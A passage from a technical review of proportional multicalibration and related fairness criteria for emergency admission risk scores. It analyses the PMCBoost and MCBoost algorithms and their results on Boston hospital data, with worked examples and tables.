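When we divide the upper limit by the lower one, r cancels, so the largest possible ratio is (1 + α)/(1 − α). The model therefore satisfies DC with ε = ln((1 + α)/(1 − α)), whatever its lowest score. The table shows the difference for α = 0.05.

| Score | True rates allowed by MC | Largest ratio between groups | True rates allowed by PMC | Largest ratio between groups |
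|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 | no limit | 0.048 to 0.053 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 3.00 | 0.095 to 0.105 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 1.40 | 0.286 to 0.316 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.476 to 0.526 | 1.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.857 to 0.947 | 1.11 |

At a score of 0.9 the two criteria are nearly the same, so almost all of PMC's extra protection goes to patients with low scores. A hospital could get the same ratio at a score of 0.1 by reducing MC's tolerance to 0.005, but its predictions would then have to be accurate to half a percentage point for high-risk patients too. La Cava and colleagues argue that this would require many unnecessary corrections, and they test the alternative in their hospital experiment.

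The 80% rule is a familiar benchmark for choosing a tolerance, although US law applies it to decisions, not calibration. If no group's rate may fall below 0.8 times that of another group with the same score, α can be at most 1/9 (0.11) under PMC. Under MC, α can be at most a ninth of the lowest score, which is 0.011 if that score is 0.1.

La Cava and colleagues also show that α-PMC implies MC with a tolerance of α/(1 − α). Since p is at most r/(1 − α), p − r is at most r·α/(1 − α), and r cannot exceed 1. When the PMC tolerance is 0.5 or more, the resulting MC tolerance is 1 or more, so they conclude that the model has no meaningful MC guarantee.

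Every model that satisfies PMC also satisfies MC at the same α, which is a tighter guarantee than the published one. PMC requires |p − r| ≤ α·p, and p is a rate, so it is at most 1 and |p − r| ≤ α. The published bound is looser because it combines a score of 1 with a true rate of 1/(1 − α), which is impossible because it is above 1. The published bound is only slightly too high at α = 0.1, where it is 0.111 instead of 0.1, but at α = 0.5 it is 1 instead of 0.5. The PMC guarantee that follows from MC depends on the lowest outcome rate. If every rate is at least ρ, an absolute error of α is at most a share α/ρ of the rate, so MC at 0.05 with rates of 0.1 and above guarantees PMC only at 0.5.

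Like sufficiency, DC alone does not ensure calibration, but La Cava and colleagues prove that it implies MC if the score is also calibrated to within δ for the whole population. In any bin, the population's outcome rate lies between the lowest and highest group rates. The score is within δ of the population's rate, so it differs from any group's rate by at most δ plus the gap between those two rates. Since the lowest rate is at least e^(−ε) times the highest, that gap is at most 1 − e^(−ε), and the MC tolerance is 1 − e^(−ε) + δ. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.02, the tolerance is about 0.115.

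Another claimed advantage of PMC is that it compares each group with its own scores, whereas DC compares every pair of groups. This saves less computation than the 1,830 pairs among 61 groups would suggest, because the largest ratio in a bin is the highest group rate divided by the lowest, and a single pass through the groups finds both rates.

A model that satisfies PMC on all the intersections of race and sex also satisfies it on the marginal groups, as with MC. If the error in each intersection is at most α times its own rate, the weighted average of the errors is at most α times the weighted average of the rates, which is the marginal group's rate. This guarantee can fail slightly if the tolerance is held at αρ below the risk floor. Let α and ρ be 0.1, and let a group consist of two equal halves with rates of 0.02 and 0.18. The halves can have errors of up to 0.010 and 0.018, which average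 0.014, but the whole group, with a rate of 0.10, is allowed an error of only 0.010.

### Counting discharges instead of admissions

A hospital could predict discharge instead of admission, so that an admission score of 0.2 becomes a discharge score of 0.8. The absolute error is the same either way, so this choice doesn't affect whether the scores satisfy MC, but it can affect whether they satisfy PMC. Suppose a group of patients has a true admission rate of 0.95 and a score of 0.855. The error is 0.095, exactly 10% of the admission rate, so the score passes with α at 0.1. But the predicted chance of discharge is 0.145, nearly three times the true chance of 0.05. If the hospital had coded discharge as the outcome, the same predictions would have failed with an error of 190%.

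Medical statisticians have long known this problem from relative risk, the ratio of a patient's risk with a treatment to the risk without it. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, recounts their two standard complaints, that results change when researchers count survivors instead of deaths, and that relative risk models can predict probabilities above 1. The loose bound of α/(1 − α) comes from the same kind of impossible probability. Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, proposed a solution in her 1958 article *Shall we count the living or the dead?* She chose the denominator according to which people an intervention acts on. A vaccine acts on those who would otherwise fall ill, so its benefit is best expressed as a share of those cases. The effect of smoking is best expressed as a share of those who would otherwise have survived, since they are the people it harms.

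Sheps was writing about treatment effects, but a hospital can apply similar reasoning to prediction errors and choose the denominator based on how it uses the score. If the concern is missed admissions among patients who seem well, the admission rate is the sensible denominator. If staff hold a bed for everyone with a score above 0.8, how much an error matters depends on how many of those patients go home. For 100 patients like those in the example, staff would expect 14 or 15 beds to free up, when the true number is about five.

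The relabelling problem also weakens the argument from trust, because equal percentage errors don't make differences equally hard to notice. With α at 0.05, a user would need about 14,000 patients from each group to detect the largest difference that PMC allows at a score of 0.1, but only about 170 at a score of 0.9, where the permitted rates are 0.857 and 0.947. A user who keeps track of the few high-scoring patients who go home could still learn to distrust the score for one group.

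The privacy interpretation has the same weakness. Kifer and Machanavajjhala's definition of pufferfish privacy covers every possible output, while DC limits only the ratio of admission rates. With a score of 0.9 and α at 0.1, PMC allows one group an admission rate of 0.82 and another a rate of 1. The ratio of admission rates is only 1.22, but every discharged patient comes from the first group, so a discharge reveals the patient's group. A bound on DC therefore does not give pufferfish privacy at the same ε unless the ratio of discharge rates has a similar bound.

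One remedy would require a small relative error for both outcomes by replacing α·p with α times the smaller of p and 1 − p. At a true rate of 0.95, the permitted error would then be 0.005 instead of 0.095. Another would compare odds, the chance of the outcome divided by the chance of its absence. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) defines the odds ratio alongside the survival ratio, which is the risk ratio with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels inverts an odds ratio, so a limit on it can apply equally in both directions. The error is clear in the example, where the true odds of admission are 19 and the predicted odds are 5.9, a ratio of 3.2. Both remedies would require more accuracy among high-risk patients, where PMC is now lenient.

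This matters less where nearly all scores are well below 0.5, as with a rare complication, because PMC already uses the smaller of the two rates there. Emergency admission rates span a much wider range. In the preprint's counts, 87% of visits by men whose race or ethnicity was unknown ended in admission. At that rate, a tolerance of 0.1 permits an error of nearly nine percentage points, compared with one point at the rate for Hispanic women.

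### Bins of equal ratio

PMC is defined for patients with exactly the same score, but the available data only allow checks in bins. A developer can make the two match by giving all the patients in a bin a single score, as the 2018 algorithm does when it finishes. That can introduce an error for a group whose scores cluster at one end of the bin. Suppose most patients in the bin from 0.1 to 0.2 have scores near the top, so the bin's single score is 0.19, but one group's average score and true rate are both 0.10. The group passes the bin check with no error, but its members then get a score that is 90% too high.

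La Cava and colleagues work out how large this effect can be. Moving a score within a bin of width λ changes it by at most λ, which is at most a share λ/ρ of the group's rate if that rate is at least ρ. A model that passes the check in bins at tolerance α therefore satisfies the full definition at α + λ/ρ. With λ and ρ both at 0.1, the tolerance becomes α + 1, which is too weak to be a useful guarantee. It allows any underestimate, because even a score of 0 has an error of only 100%, and it allows a score more than twice the true rate. MC's guarantee weakens far less, because its tolerance rises only from α to α + λ.

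Their alternative is to space the bins geometrically, so that the top of each bin is a fixed multiple of the bottom. Between ρ and 1 there are 1/λ bins, and the multiple is ρ^(−λ). With λ and ρ at 0.1 it is about 1.26, so the lowest bin runs from 0.10 to 0.126, the next from 0.126 to 0.158, and the highest from 0.79 to 1. A score in the bin can then exceed the group's average score by a factor of at most 1.26, and that average can exceed the group's true rate by a factor of at most 1 + α. The full guarantee is

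(1 + α)·ρ^(−λ) − 1,

or about 0.385 at α = 0.1. Equal-width bins would have to be less than 0.03 wide to do as well, and there would be about 35 of them instead of ten.

Geometric bins start at the floor ρ, so setting ρ to 0.1 excludes all patients with lower scores, who may make up a large part of a group whose base rate is near 0.1. If the hospital lowers ρ to 0.01 and keeps ten bins, each bin spans a factor of 1.58 and the guarantee weakens to 0.74. The preprint's algorithm, however, uses equal-width bins, and its experiments set λ to 0.1 and ρ to 0.01 or 0.001. At those settings, the bound for equal-width bins is at least α + 10. The models may well do much better than this worst case, but showing that requires test data.

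### Measuring proportional error without bins

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues at Meta (2025) take the criticism of bins further in *Measuring multi-calibration*. They object to the ECE because its value can change considerably with the choice of bins. Wider bins average out more random noise but hide more of the variation within each bin, and the paper cites proofs that no method based on bins can avoid this trade-off. They criticize only the ECE and its smoothed variants, but PMC as La Cava and colleagues measure it also depends on bins.

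Guy and colleagues use the Kuiper metric instead. They sort a group's patients by score and keep a running total of outcome minus score, where the outcome is 1 for an admission and 0 for a discharge. If the score is calibrated, the total drifts only by chance. If the score is too low across some range, the total climbs steadily over that range. The metric is the largest net change in this total over any range of scores, divided by the number of patients, so there is no bin width to choose.

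To make this proportional, they take a weighted average of the patients' differences. Each patient's weight is 1/score, so a patient with a score of 0.1 counts five times as much as one with a score of 0.5. For the risk floor, they either cap the weight at 1/ρ or use 1/(score + ρ). The next table applies these weights, with ρ = 0.1, to the invented admission score for 1,000 patients from the first worked example.

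| Average score | Share of patients | Share of weight, 1/score | Share of weight, capped at 1/ρ | Share of weight, 1/(score + ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 40% | 72% | 61% | 60% |
| 0.15 | 30% | 22% | 30% | 29% |
| 0.45 | 20% | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| 0.82 | 10% | 1% | 2% | 3% |

The two versions with a floor give almost the same result here. Without a floor, random noise among low scores would be a serious problem, because the weight multiplies the variance of each patient's outcome, score × (1 − score), by 1/score². A patient with a score of 0.01 therefore adds 99 times as much variance to the total as one with a score of 0.5.

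Guy and colleagues treat this reformulation as the same idea as PMC, but it divides by the score instead of the observed rate, which reverses the asymmetry between overestimates and underestimates. If a group has a score of 0.05 and a true rate of 0.20, the error is 75% of the true rate but 300% of the score. If the score is 0.20 and the true rate is 0.05, the error is 300% of the true rate but 75% of the score. The reformulated version therefore penalizes underestimates more, which suits a hospital mainly concerned about missed admissions. It also avoids a denominator that is noisy in small samples, because the scores are fixed before the outcomes are known. It still depends on which outcome is predicted, because predicting discharge instead of admission would change the weight to 1/(1 − score).

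"Fair admission risk prediction with proportional multicalibration" notes that the weighting emphasizes false positives more than false negatives, as long as the scores separate the two outcomes well. Most of the patients given more weight have low scores and are not admitted, so the only possible error for them is a false positive. But a patient with a score of 0.05 who does need admission, a potential false negative, also gets a weight of 20.

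Comparing many groups raises another problem, because PMC and MC both measure a model by its worst group, and the worst result in a long list often comes from a tiny group with an unlucky sample. Guy and colleagues demonstrated this with census data on 134,094 California households, using a model that predicted which of them owned a tablet computer. They compared the worst result among up to 1,000 randomly generated subgroups before and after recalibrating the model. Recalibration reduced overall miscalibration from 0.057 to 0.004, but the worst subgroup's metric rose from 0.41 to 0.53. A perfectly calibrated model would have produced about 0.2 by chance in subgroups that small. Guy and colleagues therefore divide each group's metric by the noise expected in that group, relative to the noise in the whole population. With this adjustment, the worst result fell from 0.057 to 0.017 after recalibration.

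La Cava and colleagues instead control noise with a minimum bin size, as the 2018 algorithm does. They set it at a fraction αλγ of all patients. With α and λ at 0.1 and γ at 0.05, that is one patient in 2,000, or 80 of the 160,016 Boston visits that Lett and colleagues used. Because the minimum is proportional to α, a stricter tolerance also allows smaller bins. At α = 0.01, the minimum is eight visits. The observed rate in a bin of eight can only be a multiple of 0.125, so a relative error below 1% would be mostly luck.

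A drawback of the adjustment for noise is that it gives small groups less influence. A group's result counts roughly in proportion to the square root of its size. *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2023) supplied the theory for this scaling. In the Boston data, the error for the 427 visits by American Indian and Alaska Native patients would be multiplied by about 0.05 if their scores were distributed like everyone else's. An error of 30 percentage points for these patients would then count less than an error of two points across the whole population. Guy and colleagues accept this because they expect developers to fix the large problems first and then turn to smaller groups.

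*MCGrad* (2025) uses the metric and describes it as measuring the "strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration" across protected groups. Strong evidence is a good basis for deciding what to correct next, but a hospital also needs to know how large the error is in each group. The hospital would have to report each group's relative error separately, with a confidence interval to show how much of it could be due to chance.

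## Emergency admissions in MIMIC-IV: enforcing the proportional criterion

The PMCBoost algorithm corrects a trained model's scores until they satisfy proportional multicalibration. It runs the same loop as MCBoost but with a different rule for when to make a correction. MCBoost shifts a group's scores in a bin if their average differs from the observed rate by more than α, while PMCBoost shifts them if the difference is at least α times the observed rate. La Cava and colleagues compared the two on emergency visits in Boston. PMCBoost came closer to the proportional criterion with fewer corrections, but even its best models had relative errors well above most of the tolerances the team had set.

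### When PMCBoost makes a correction

At the same α, PMCBoost's threshold is never higher than MCBoost's and is much lower where risk is low. The size of a correction is the same in both algorithms.

In an invented example, a group has 500 patients in the bin from 0.1 to 0.2. Their average score is 0.16, but only 60 needed admission, a rate of 0.12. With α at 0.1, MCBoost doesn't change these scores, because the gap of 0.04 is below 0.1. The gap exceeds PMCBoost's threshold of 0.1 × 0.12, or 0.012, so PMCBoost lowers all 500 scores by 0.04.

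One correction may not be enough, because it can move patients into another bin. Suppose 100 of the 500 patients started with a score of 0.12 and the other 400 with 0.17, and the observed rate was 0.12 in both sets. Suppose also that nobody else in the group has a score below 0.1.

| | 100 patients | 400 patients | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0.12 | 0.12 | |
| Initial score | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.00200 |
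| After the first correction | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.00040 |
| After the second correction | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.00008 |

The first correction lowers the scores of the 100 patients, which were right, and moves these patients into the bin below. Their average score there is 0.08 and their observed rate is 0.12, so PMCBoost raises their scores again on the next pass. All 500 patients are then back in one bin with an average score of 0.128. The remaining gap of 0.008 is below the threshold, so the algorithm stops.

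The preprint's algorithm skips bins whose admission rate is at or below the risk floor ρ, while the published version corrects them if the gap between the average score and the admission rate is at least αρ. Suppose ρ is 0.01 and a bin of 300 patients has an average score of 0.03, but only two of them need admission. The preprint's algorithm leaves their scores unchanged, while the published version lowers them by about 0.023.

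The newer rule is riskier for small groups of patients. If 20 patients have a true admission rate of 0.1, there is a 12% chance that none of them will need admission. PMCBoost would then push their scores towards zero, and similar patients would get a bed late.

### The worst case

La Cava and colleagues prove that PMCBoost stops, using the same squared-error argument as for MCBoost. Call one group's patients in one bin a cell. The smallest cell that PMCBoost will correct holds a fraction αλγ of all patients, and the smallest shift it makes is αρ. Each correction therefore lowers the mean squared error by at least

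αλγ × (αρ)² = α³ρ²λγ.

That error starts at no more than 1, so there can be at most 1/(α³ρ²λγ) corrections. With α, λ and ρ at 0.1 and γ at 0.05, the limit is 20 million, compared with 200,000 for MCBoost at the same α. In the worst case, each full pass through |C| groups and 1/λ bins leads to only one correction, so the number of steps is O(|C|/(α³λ²ρ²γ)).

A hospital could also reach the proportional criterion by running MCBoost with its tolerance reduced to αρ, provided that every observed rate is at least ρ. Substituting αρ for α in MCBoost's worst-case bound on steps gives |C|/(α³ρ³λ²γ), which is 1/ρ times PMCBoost's bound. The factor is 10 when ρ is 0.1 and 100 when ρ is 0.01.

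Both bounds describe worst cases, and the smallest shift is αρ in both. MCBoost's bound is larger only because its minimum cell size depends on its tolerance, so a stricter tolerance also makes it correct smaller cells. If MCBoost used the same minimum cell size as PMCBoost, the two bounds would be the same. The difference between them therefore has little to do with wasted corrections among high-risk patients, and the number of corrections each algorithm needs on real patients is better evidence.

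### The visits, the models and the settings

The MIMIC-IV-ED database holds more than 440,000 visits, and La Cava and colleagues used 173,561 of them. Overall, 31% ended in admission, but the rate ranged from 10% to 87% across groups.

| | Women: share of all visits | Women: admission rate | Men: share of all visits | Men: admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.1% | 27% | 0.1% | 48% |
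| Asian | 2.1% | 29% | 1.4% | 43% |
| Black | 15.8% | 11% | 8.3% | 18% |
| Hispanic | 5.9% | 10% | 3.3% | 20% |
| Other | 3.0% | 24% | 2.2% | 38% |
| Unknown | 1.2% | 71% | 1.4% | 87% |
| White | 28.9% | 36% | 26.2% | 42% |

The models predicted admission from information available just after triage, including vital signs, the main complaint, a pain score, the triage nurse's urgency rating, and the number of earlier visits and admissions. The inputs also included age, race or ethnicity, gender, marital status, insurance and primary language, so the models could adjust for group differences before any correction.

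The preprint tested random forests and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The published paper added a neural network and changed the grid of settings. In the preprint, the tolerance α was 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 (the plots also include 0.15), the minimum group share γ was 0.05 or 0.1, and the risk floor ρ was 0.001 or 0.01. The bin width was always 0.1. The team defined groups by race and gender in some runs and added insurance in others.

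For each combination of settings, the team shuffled the visits 100 times, each time fitting the model on most of them and testing it on the rest. (The preprint gives the test share as 20% in one place and 25% in another.) They recorded the AUROC and three losses, each the worst result in any cell large enough to count. MC loss is the largest gap between average score and observed rate. PMC loss divides each gap by the observed rate before taking the largest. DC loss measures how far the outcome rates of two groups differ within the same bin.

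### What the corrections changed

In the preprint's comparison of medians, PMCBoost reduced PMC loss by 40% for logistic regression and by 79% for random forests. It reduced DC loss by 27% for both. For random forests, it even reduced MC loss slightly more than MCBoost did, by 23% against 19%. AUROC changed by less than 0.1% and was roughly 0.86 to 0.88 for all the models.

The random forests started with a higher loss. Their median PMC loss was never below 0.28 after correction, so before the 79% reduction it must have been at least 1.3. A loss above 1 can only come from an overestimate, so in its worst cell the uncorrected random forest typically predicted more than twice as many admissions as there were.

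Logistic regression gained less, and in the published results its median MC loss rose under both methods. One likely reason is that an unpenalised logistic regression already makes the average training error zero for each race and each gender among its inputs. The remaining error is in combinations of race and gender and at particular score levels, and much of it may be due to chance. Correcting chance errors makes the scores worse for new patients.

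The preprint also reports how many corrections each algorithm made at its lowest-loss settings. The figures below are medians, and times are for a single processor core.

| Loss | Model | MCBoost: loss | Corrections | Seconds | PMCBoost: loss | Corrections | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC loss | Logistic regression | 0.116 | 0 | 32 | 0.108 | 30 | 58 |
| MC loss | Random forest | 0.147 | 82 | 44 | 0.135 | 172 | 80 |
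| PMC loss | Logistic regression | 0.334 | 376 | 111 | 0.287 | 52 | 67 |
| PMC loss | Random forest | 0.356 | 504 | 107 | 0.325 | 188 | 82 |

The zero in the first row means that in at least half the trials, MCBoost did best on its own criterion when it left logistic regression unchanged. The MC loss of 0.116 is therefore roughly that of the uncorrected model, and PMCBoost's 0.108 is only a small improvement.

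To reach its lowest PMC loss, MCBoost needed about seven times as many corrections as PMCBoost for logistic regression and nearly three times as many for random forests. This supports the claim that the proportional threshold lowers PMC loss more directly. The difference in time was smaller, with PMCBoost taking between a quarter and two fifths less. A hospital would hardly notice this, since the median times were all under two minutes, and La Cava and colleagues caution that they measured the times on a cluster of different machines. The median numbers of corrections were in the hundreds at most, far below the worst-case limit of two billion at α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01.

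### Counting the winners

La Cava and colleagues also counted how often each method produced the best model in a trial, whatever its settings.

| | No correction | MCBoost | PMCBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AUROC | 5 | 88 | 6 |
| Lowest MC loss | 8 | 21 | 70 |
| Lowest PMC loss | 0 | 27 | 72 |
| Lowest DC loss | 0 | 36 | 63 |

(There were 100 trials, but each row adds up to 99.)

Enforcing the proportional criterion reduced AUROC very little. MCBoost had 88 wins on AUROC, but the margins were tiny. In the preprint's plots of AUROC against tolerance, the methods have the same values to two decimal places. Still, a hospital interested only in ranking patients has no reason to prefer PMCBoost.

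The AUROC also doesn't measure whether the corrections change decisions at a fixed cut-off. Suppose staff reserve a bed for everyone with a score of at least 0.30, and PMCBoost lowers a group's scores from 0.32 to 0.28. The ranking within the group stays the same, but these patients no longer get a reserved bed. The abstract's phrase "virtually no cost in terms of classification performance" is therefore too broad if the evidence is the AUROC.

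PMCBoost's wins on the three losses are more substantial, though the count of wins favours it somewhat because it had twice as many settings to try. The preprint's grid included two values of ρ, which MCBoost doesn't use. The team also picked the best settings by their results on the test visits. A hospital would have to choose its settings before seeing such results, so it should expect somewhat higher losses than the preprint's best.

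The preprint gives a p-value of 9 × 10⁻²⁶ for the difference between the 23% and 19% reductions in MC loss. The test treats the 100 trials as independent, but they all reshuffle the same visits to one hospital. The p-value is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a lucky split of these data, but it provides little evidence about whether PMCBoost would beat MCBoost at another hospital.

The comparison also omits a simpler alternative, isotonic regression, which passes every score through one rising curve regardless of group. Guy and colleagues found it competitive with methods designed for multicalibration, on census data and on records of a charity's donors. In one test on 10,680 households in Orange County, California, it reduced their noise-adjusted worst-group metric from 0.073 to 0.041. If the Boston random forests overestimated low risks in every group, a single curve could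 have removed part of that error. The published reductions combine this kind of improvement with whatever PMCBoost gained by treating groups separately.

### Why the remaining errors were so large

At the best tolerance for each method, the median PMC losses on test data were as follows.

| Model | Groups defined by | MCBoost | PMCBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Race and gender | 0.36 | 0.29 |
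| Logistic regression | Race, gender and insurance | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Random forest | Race and gender | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Random forest | Race, gender and insurance | 0.30 | 0.28 |

PMCBoost has the lower loss every time, but by only 0.02 when the groups include insurance. None of these losses is close to the tolerances in the preprint's grid, which go up to 0.15. The published paper reprints these results and the counts of winners unchanged, so both probably come from the earlier run, which had no neural network and skipped bins below the floor.

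A loss of 0.28 is too large to provide the guarantee that motivated the method. Under a tolerance of 0.28, two groups with the same score can have admission rates that differ by a factor of 1.28/0.72, or about 1.8, whereas the 80% rule allows a factor of 1.25.

The algorithm stops only when no cell in its own data violates the tolerance, so the large losses must come from differences between the test visits and those used for the corrections. Some of this is overfitting. The preprint found that lowering α usually didn't reduce MCBoost's MC loss, and suggests that the smaller corrections were fitting chance patterns. *MCGrad* lists such damage to model performance as a risk of existing multicalibration methods, which it says have had limited uptake in industry.

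We can see how easily it happens from the number of patients in the smallest cells. PMCBoost corrects any cell with at least a fraction αλγ of the visits, while the preprint's definition of the losses counts cells with at least αλ. The next table assumes that γ is 0.05, that three quarters of the visits are available for corrections, and that the true admission rate in the cell is 0.15. The standard error, given as a share of the true rate, is the typical size of a chance deviation in the observed rate.

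| Tolerance α | Smallest cell corrected | Standard error | Smallest cell counted in the loss | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66 visits | 29% | 434 visits | 11% |
| 0.05 | 33 visits | 41% | 217 visits | 16% |
| 0.01 | 7 visits | 90% | 44 visits | 36% |
| 0.001 | 1 visit | 238% | 5 visits | 106% |

At every tolerance in the table, the standard error in the smallest cell is larger than the error that the algorithm is supposed to remove. At α = 0.1, PMCBoost would correct a cell of 66 visits for a deviation of 10%, although chance alone typically produces a deviation of about 29%. At α = 0.001, it can adjust a single patient's score to match that patient's own outcome. Most cells are larger and give more reliable estimates of the error, but the worst result tends to come from the small ones.

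Chance also inflates the losses. If a perfectly calibrated model had a dozen cells of 434 visits, each with a true rate of 0.15, the largest of the twelve relative errors would typically be a little over 20%, not far below the best losses in the experiment. If the team measured each model's loss with the α it was trained on, it also scored the strict models on smaller, noisier cells than the lenient ones, which would make the comparison between tolerances unfair.

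Guy and colleagues adjust their own metric for such noise and call the unadjusted worst-group error "completely useless". That is too harsh for the Boston losses, because the subgroups in Guy and colleagues' work could have as few as ten members, while the Boston definition requires more than 400 visits in a cell at α = 0.1. PMCBoost also repeatedly beat MCBoost on these losses, which would be unlikely if they were all noise.

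A simple simulation could estimate how much of the remaining loss is due to chance. An analyst could treat the model's scores as the true probabilities, draw an artificial outcome for every test visit, and calculate the PMC loss. Repeating this a thousand times would show the range of losses to expect from a perfect model with the same cells. If these losses were around 0.25, chance could account for most of a loss of 0.28, but if they were around 0.10, PMCBoost would have left considerable real error uncorrected.

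### Groups too small to count

The minimum group share, γ, strongly affects which patients the experiment covers. With γ at 0.05, a group needs 8,679 of the 173,561 visits to be included, and only five of the fourteen groups defined by race and gender have that many: White women, White men, Black women, Black men and Hispanic women. The other nine groups account for 15% of visits. With γ at 0.1, Black men and Hispanic women drop out too, and the excluded groups account for 29% of visits in total.

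The groups with the highest admission rates are among those excluded. In the five groups large enough to count, rates run only from 10% to 42%, which supports a proportional measure less strongly than the full range of 10% to 87%. Adding insurance to the definition divides the groups further, so fewer of them can reach the minimum size. This may explain the lower losses in those runs, since the worst of a few large cells is usually less extreme than the worst of many small ones.

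A figure in the published paper nevertheless shows PMCBoost correcting small groups. This may be because the loop, as the preprint describes it, checks only whether a cell holds a fraction αλγ of the visits. The user or another part of the program has to ensure that each whole group on the list reaches γ. If neither does, Asian women, with about 2,700 visits available for corrections, would have enough patients in many bins to pass the minimum of 66.

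The difference matters for the nine small groups. If the program drops them, their scores don't change. If it corrects them but the loss excludes them, their scores change, and the published results can't show whether the new scores are better. Cava Lab's project page, *Reducing health disparities in clinical decision support with machine learning*, lists PMCBoost among its released code. A hospital planning to use the program should check in that code how it applies γ, then report the number of corrections and the test error for each group by name.

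### An error in the formula for DC loss

The preprint defines differential calibration by the ratio of two groups' outcome rates, but its formula for DC loss takes the logarithm of the difference between those rates. With rates of 0.30 and 0.10, the logarithm of the ratio is ln 3, or 1.10. The logarithm of the difference is ln 0.20, or −1.61, and it would be minus infinity if the two groups had equal rates.

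The printed formula probably contains a misprint. Two rates can differ by at most 1, so the formula can never give a positive number, yet the DC losses in the preprint's plot are all positive, ranging from about 0.2 to 1.4. These values make sense as logarithms of ratios, with 0.2 corresponding to a ratio of 1.2 and 1.4 to a ratio of about 4. On this reading, a 27% reduction would take a DC loss of 1.0 to 0.73, so one group's rate would be 2.1 times another's instead of 2.7 times.

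Even with the right formula, DC loss in bins is hard to interpret at low risk. Suppose the scores are perfectly calibrated, and in the bin from 0 to 0.1 one group has an average score of 0.03 and another 0.06. Their admission rates differ by a factor of two, which gives a DC loss of 0.69, although patients with the same score have the same risk in both groups. PMC loss avoids this problem because it compares each group's admission rate with that group's own average score. Some of the DC loss that remained after correction may therefore come from the width of the bins, and correcting the scores is unlikely to remove that part.

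### One task, and no clinicians

La Cava and colleagues acknowledge that they tested PMCBoost on a single real-world task and call for trials on more problems. All the visits came from one hospital, and the random splits mixed visits from the whole period. The experiment therefore doesn't reproduce how a hospital would use the method, which is to correct its model on past patients and apply it to future ones, whose admission rates may have changed.

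They also leave open how many patients the proportional criterion requires and how much accuracy a corrected model might lose. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) studies sample size for ordinary multicalibration. It also proves that estimating the error of a given score can be computationally harder than learning a multicalibrated one. With fourteen groups and ten bins, the difficulty is that many of the 140 cells contain too few patients. Computation isn't an obstacle, because a program can check all the cells almost instantly.

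The experiment didn't test the argument from trust either, as La Cava and colleagues recognise. No nurse or bed manager saw the scores, so the fall in DC loss shows only that the groups' admission rates became more alike within the same bins. To test the effect on trust, researchers would have to give staff corrected and uncorrected scores over some months and record how often staff overrode each type for patients in each group.

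## Two Boston emergency departments: single attributes or intersections

Multicalibration on every combination of race and gender also covers race and gender separately, but the reverse doesn't hold. Correcting for single attributes might still remove most of the error in the combined groups, and a hospital could then use the shorter list of groups. Lett and colleagues measured this in their 2025 study of admission scores at two Boston emergency departments. Correcting for intersections worked better at both, but at the children's hospital, correcting for single attributes alone achieved most of the improvement.

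The study used ordinary multicalibration, with a fixed absolute tolerance, rather than the proportional version La Cava and colleagues had proposed two years earlier. It therefore provides evidence about which groups to list, but only indirect evidence about how to measure calibration error.

### The visits and the four treatments

The adult data are the 160,016 visits from MIMIC-IV-ED, of which 29.5% ended in admission. The other 22,222 visits were to Boston Children's Hospital, where the patients' average age was eight and 16.3% of visits ended in admission. The children's model had 155 inputs and the adult model 60, partly because the children's data included laboratory tests and medicines from the first hour of the stay. The children's visits are dated June to August 2019 in the published paper but 2017 to 2018 in the preprint, *Intersectional Consequences for Marginal Fairness in Prediction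 Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues). If the later dates are right, the children's data don't cover winter, when respiratory infections put many children in hospital.

Lett and colleagues trained random forests and logistic regression models and compared four treatments:

- no correction
- correction for one attribute, such as gender
- correction for all the attributes side by side, which they call marginal
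- correction for intersections, such as Black women

The tolerance α was 0.01 and the minimum group share γ was 0.001. The team repeated the experiment on 100 random splits, each with half the visits for training and half for testing.

### How much single attributes achieve

The table gives the mean ECE on the test visits, averaged over the intersectional groups.

| | No correction | Marginal correction | Intersectional correction |
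|---|---|---|---|
| Adults (MIMIC-IV) | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Boston Children's Hospital | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |

Marginal correction achieved half of the total improvement for adults and about four fifths of it for children. Admission rates may explain the difference. At the children's hospital, 17% of boys' visits and 16% of girls' visits ended in admission, and the sexes were also close within the larger racial groups, so combining race with gender could add little. Among adults, the men's rate exceeded the women's by 6 percentage points for White patients, 10 for Hispanic patients and 21 for American Indian or Alaska Native patients.

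The extra benefit of intersections reported in the abstract, 5.7% to 11.1%, is a share of the uncorrected error. Compared with marginal correction, intersectional correction reduced the error by 12% for adults and 7% for children. The AUROC stayed within 0.01 of the uncorrected models' 0.85 for adults and 0.88 for children.

### Large relative errors in low-risk groups

Lett and colleagues report that four adult groups had a significantly lower ECE with intersectional correction than with marginal correction. The next table gives their results, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column divides the remaining error by the group's admission rate.

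| Group | Visits | Admission rate | ECE, marginal | ECE, intersectional | Remaining error as a share of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native men | 170 | 48% | 0.119 (0.060 to 0.163) | 0.097 (0.033 to 0.159) | 20% |
| Asian men | 2,384 | 43% | 0.091 (0.071 to 0.110) | 0.062 (0.034 to 0.090) | 14% |
| Hispanic women | 10,262 | 10% | 0.104 (0.089 to 0.110) | 0.088 (0.069 to 0.100) | 85% |
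| Black women | 27,486 | 11% | 0.102 (0.095 to 0.107) | 0.089 (0.072 to 0.095) | 78% |

The last column shows the kind of disparity that the proportional criterion is meant to remove, though it isn't a PMC loss because the ECE averages over all of a group's bins. After correction, the average error for Black and Hispanic women was still around four fifths of their admission rate.

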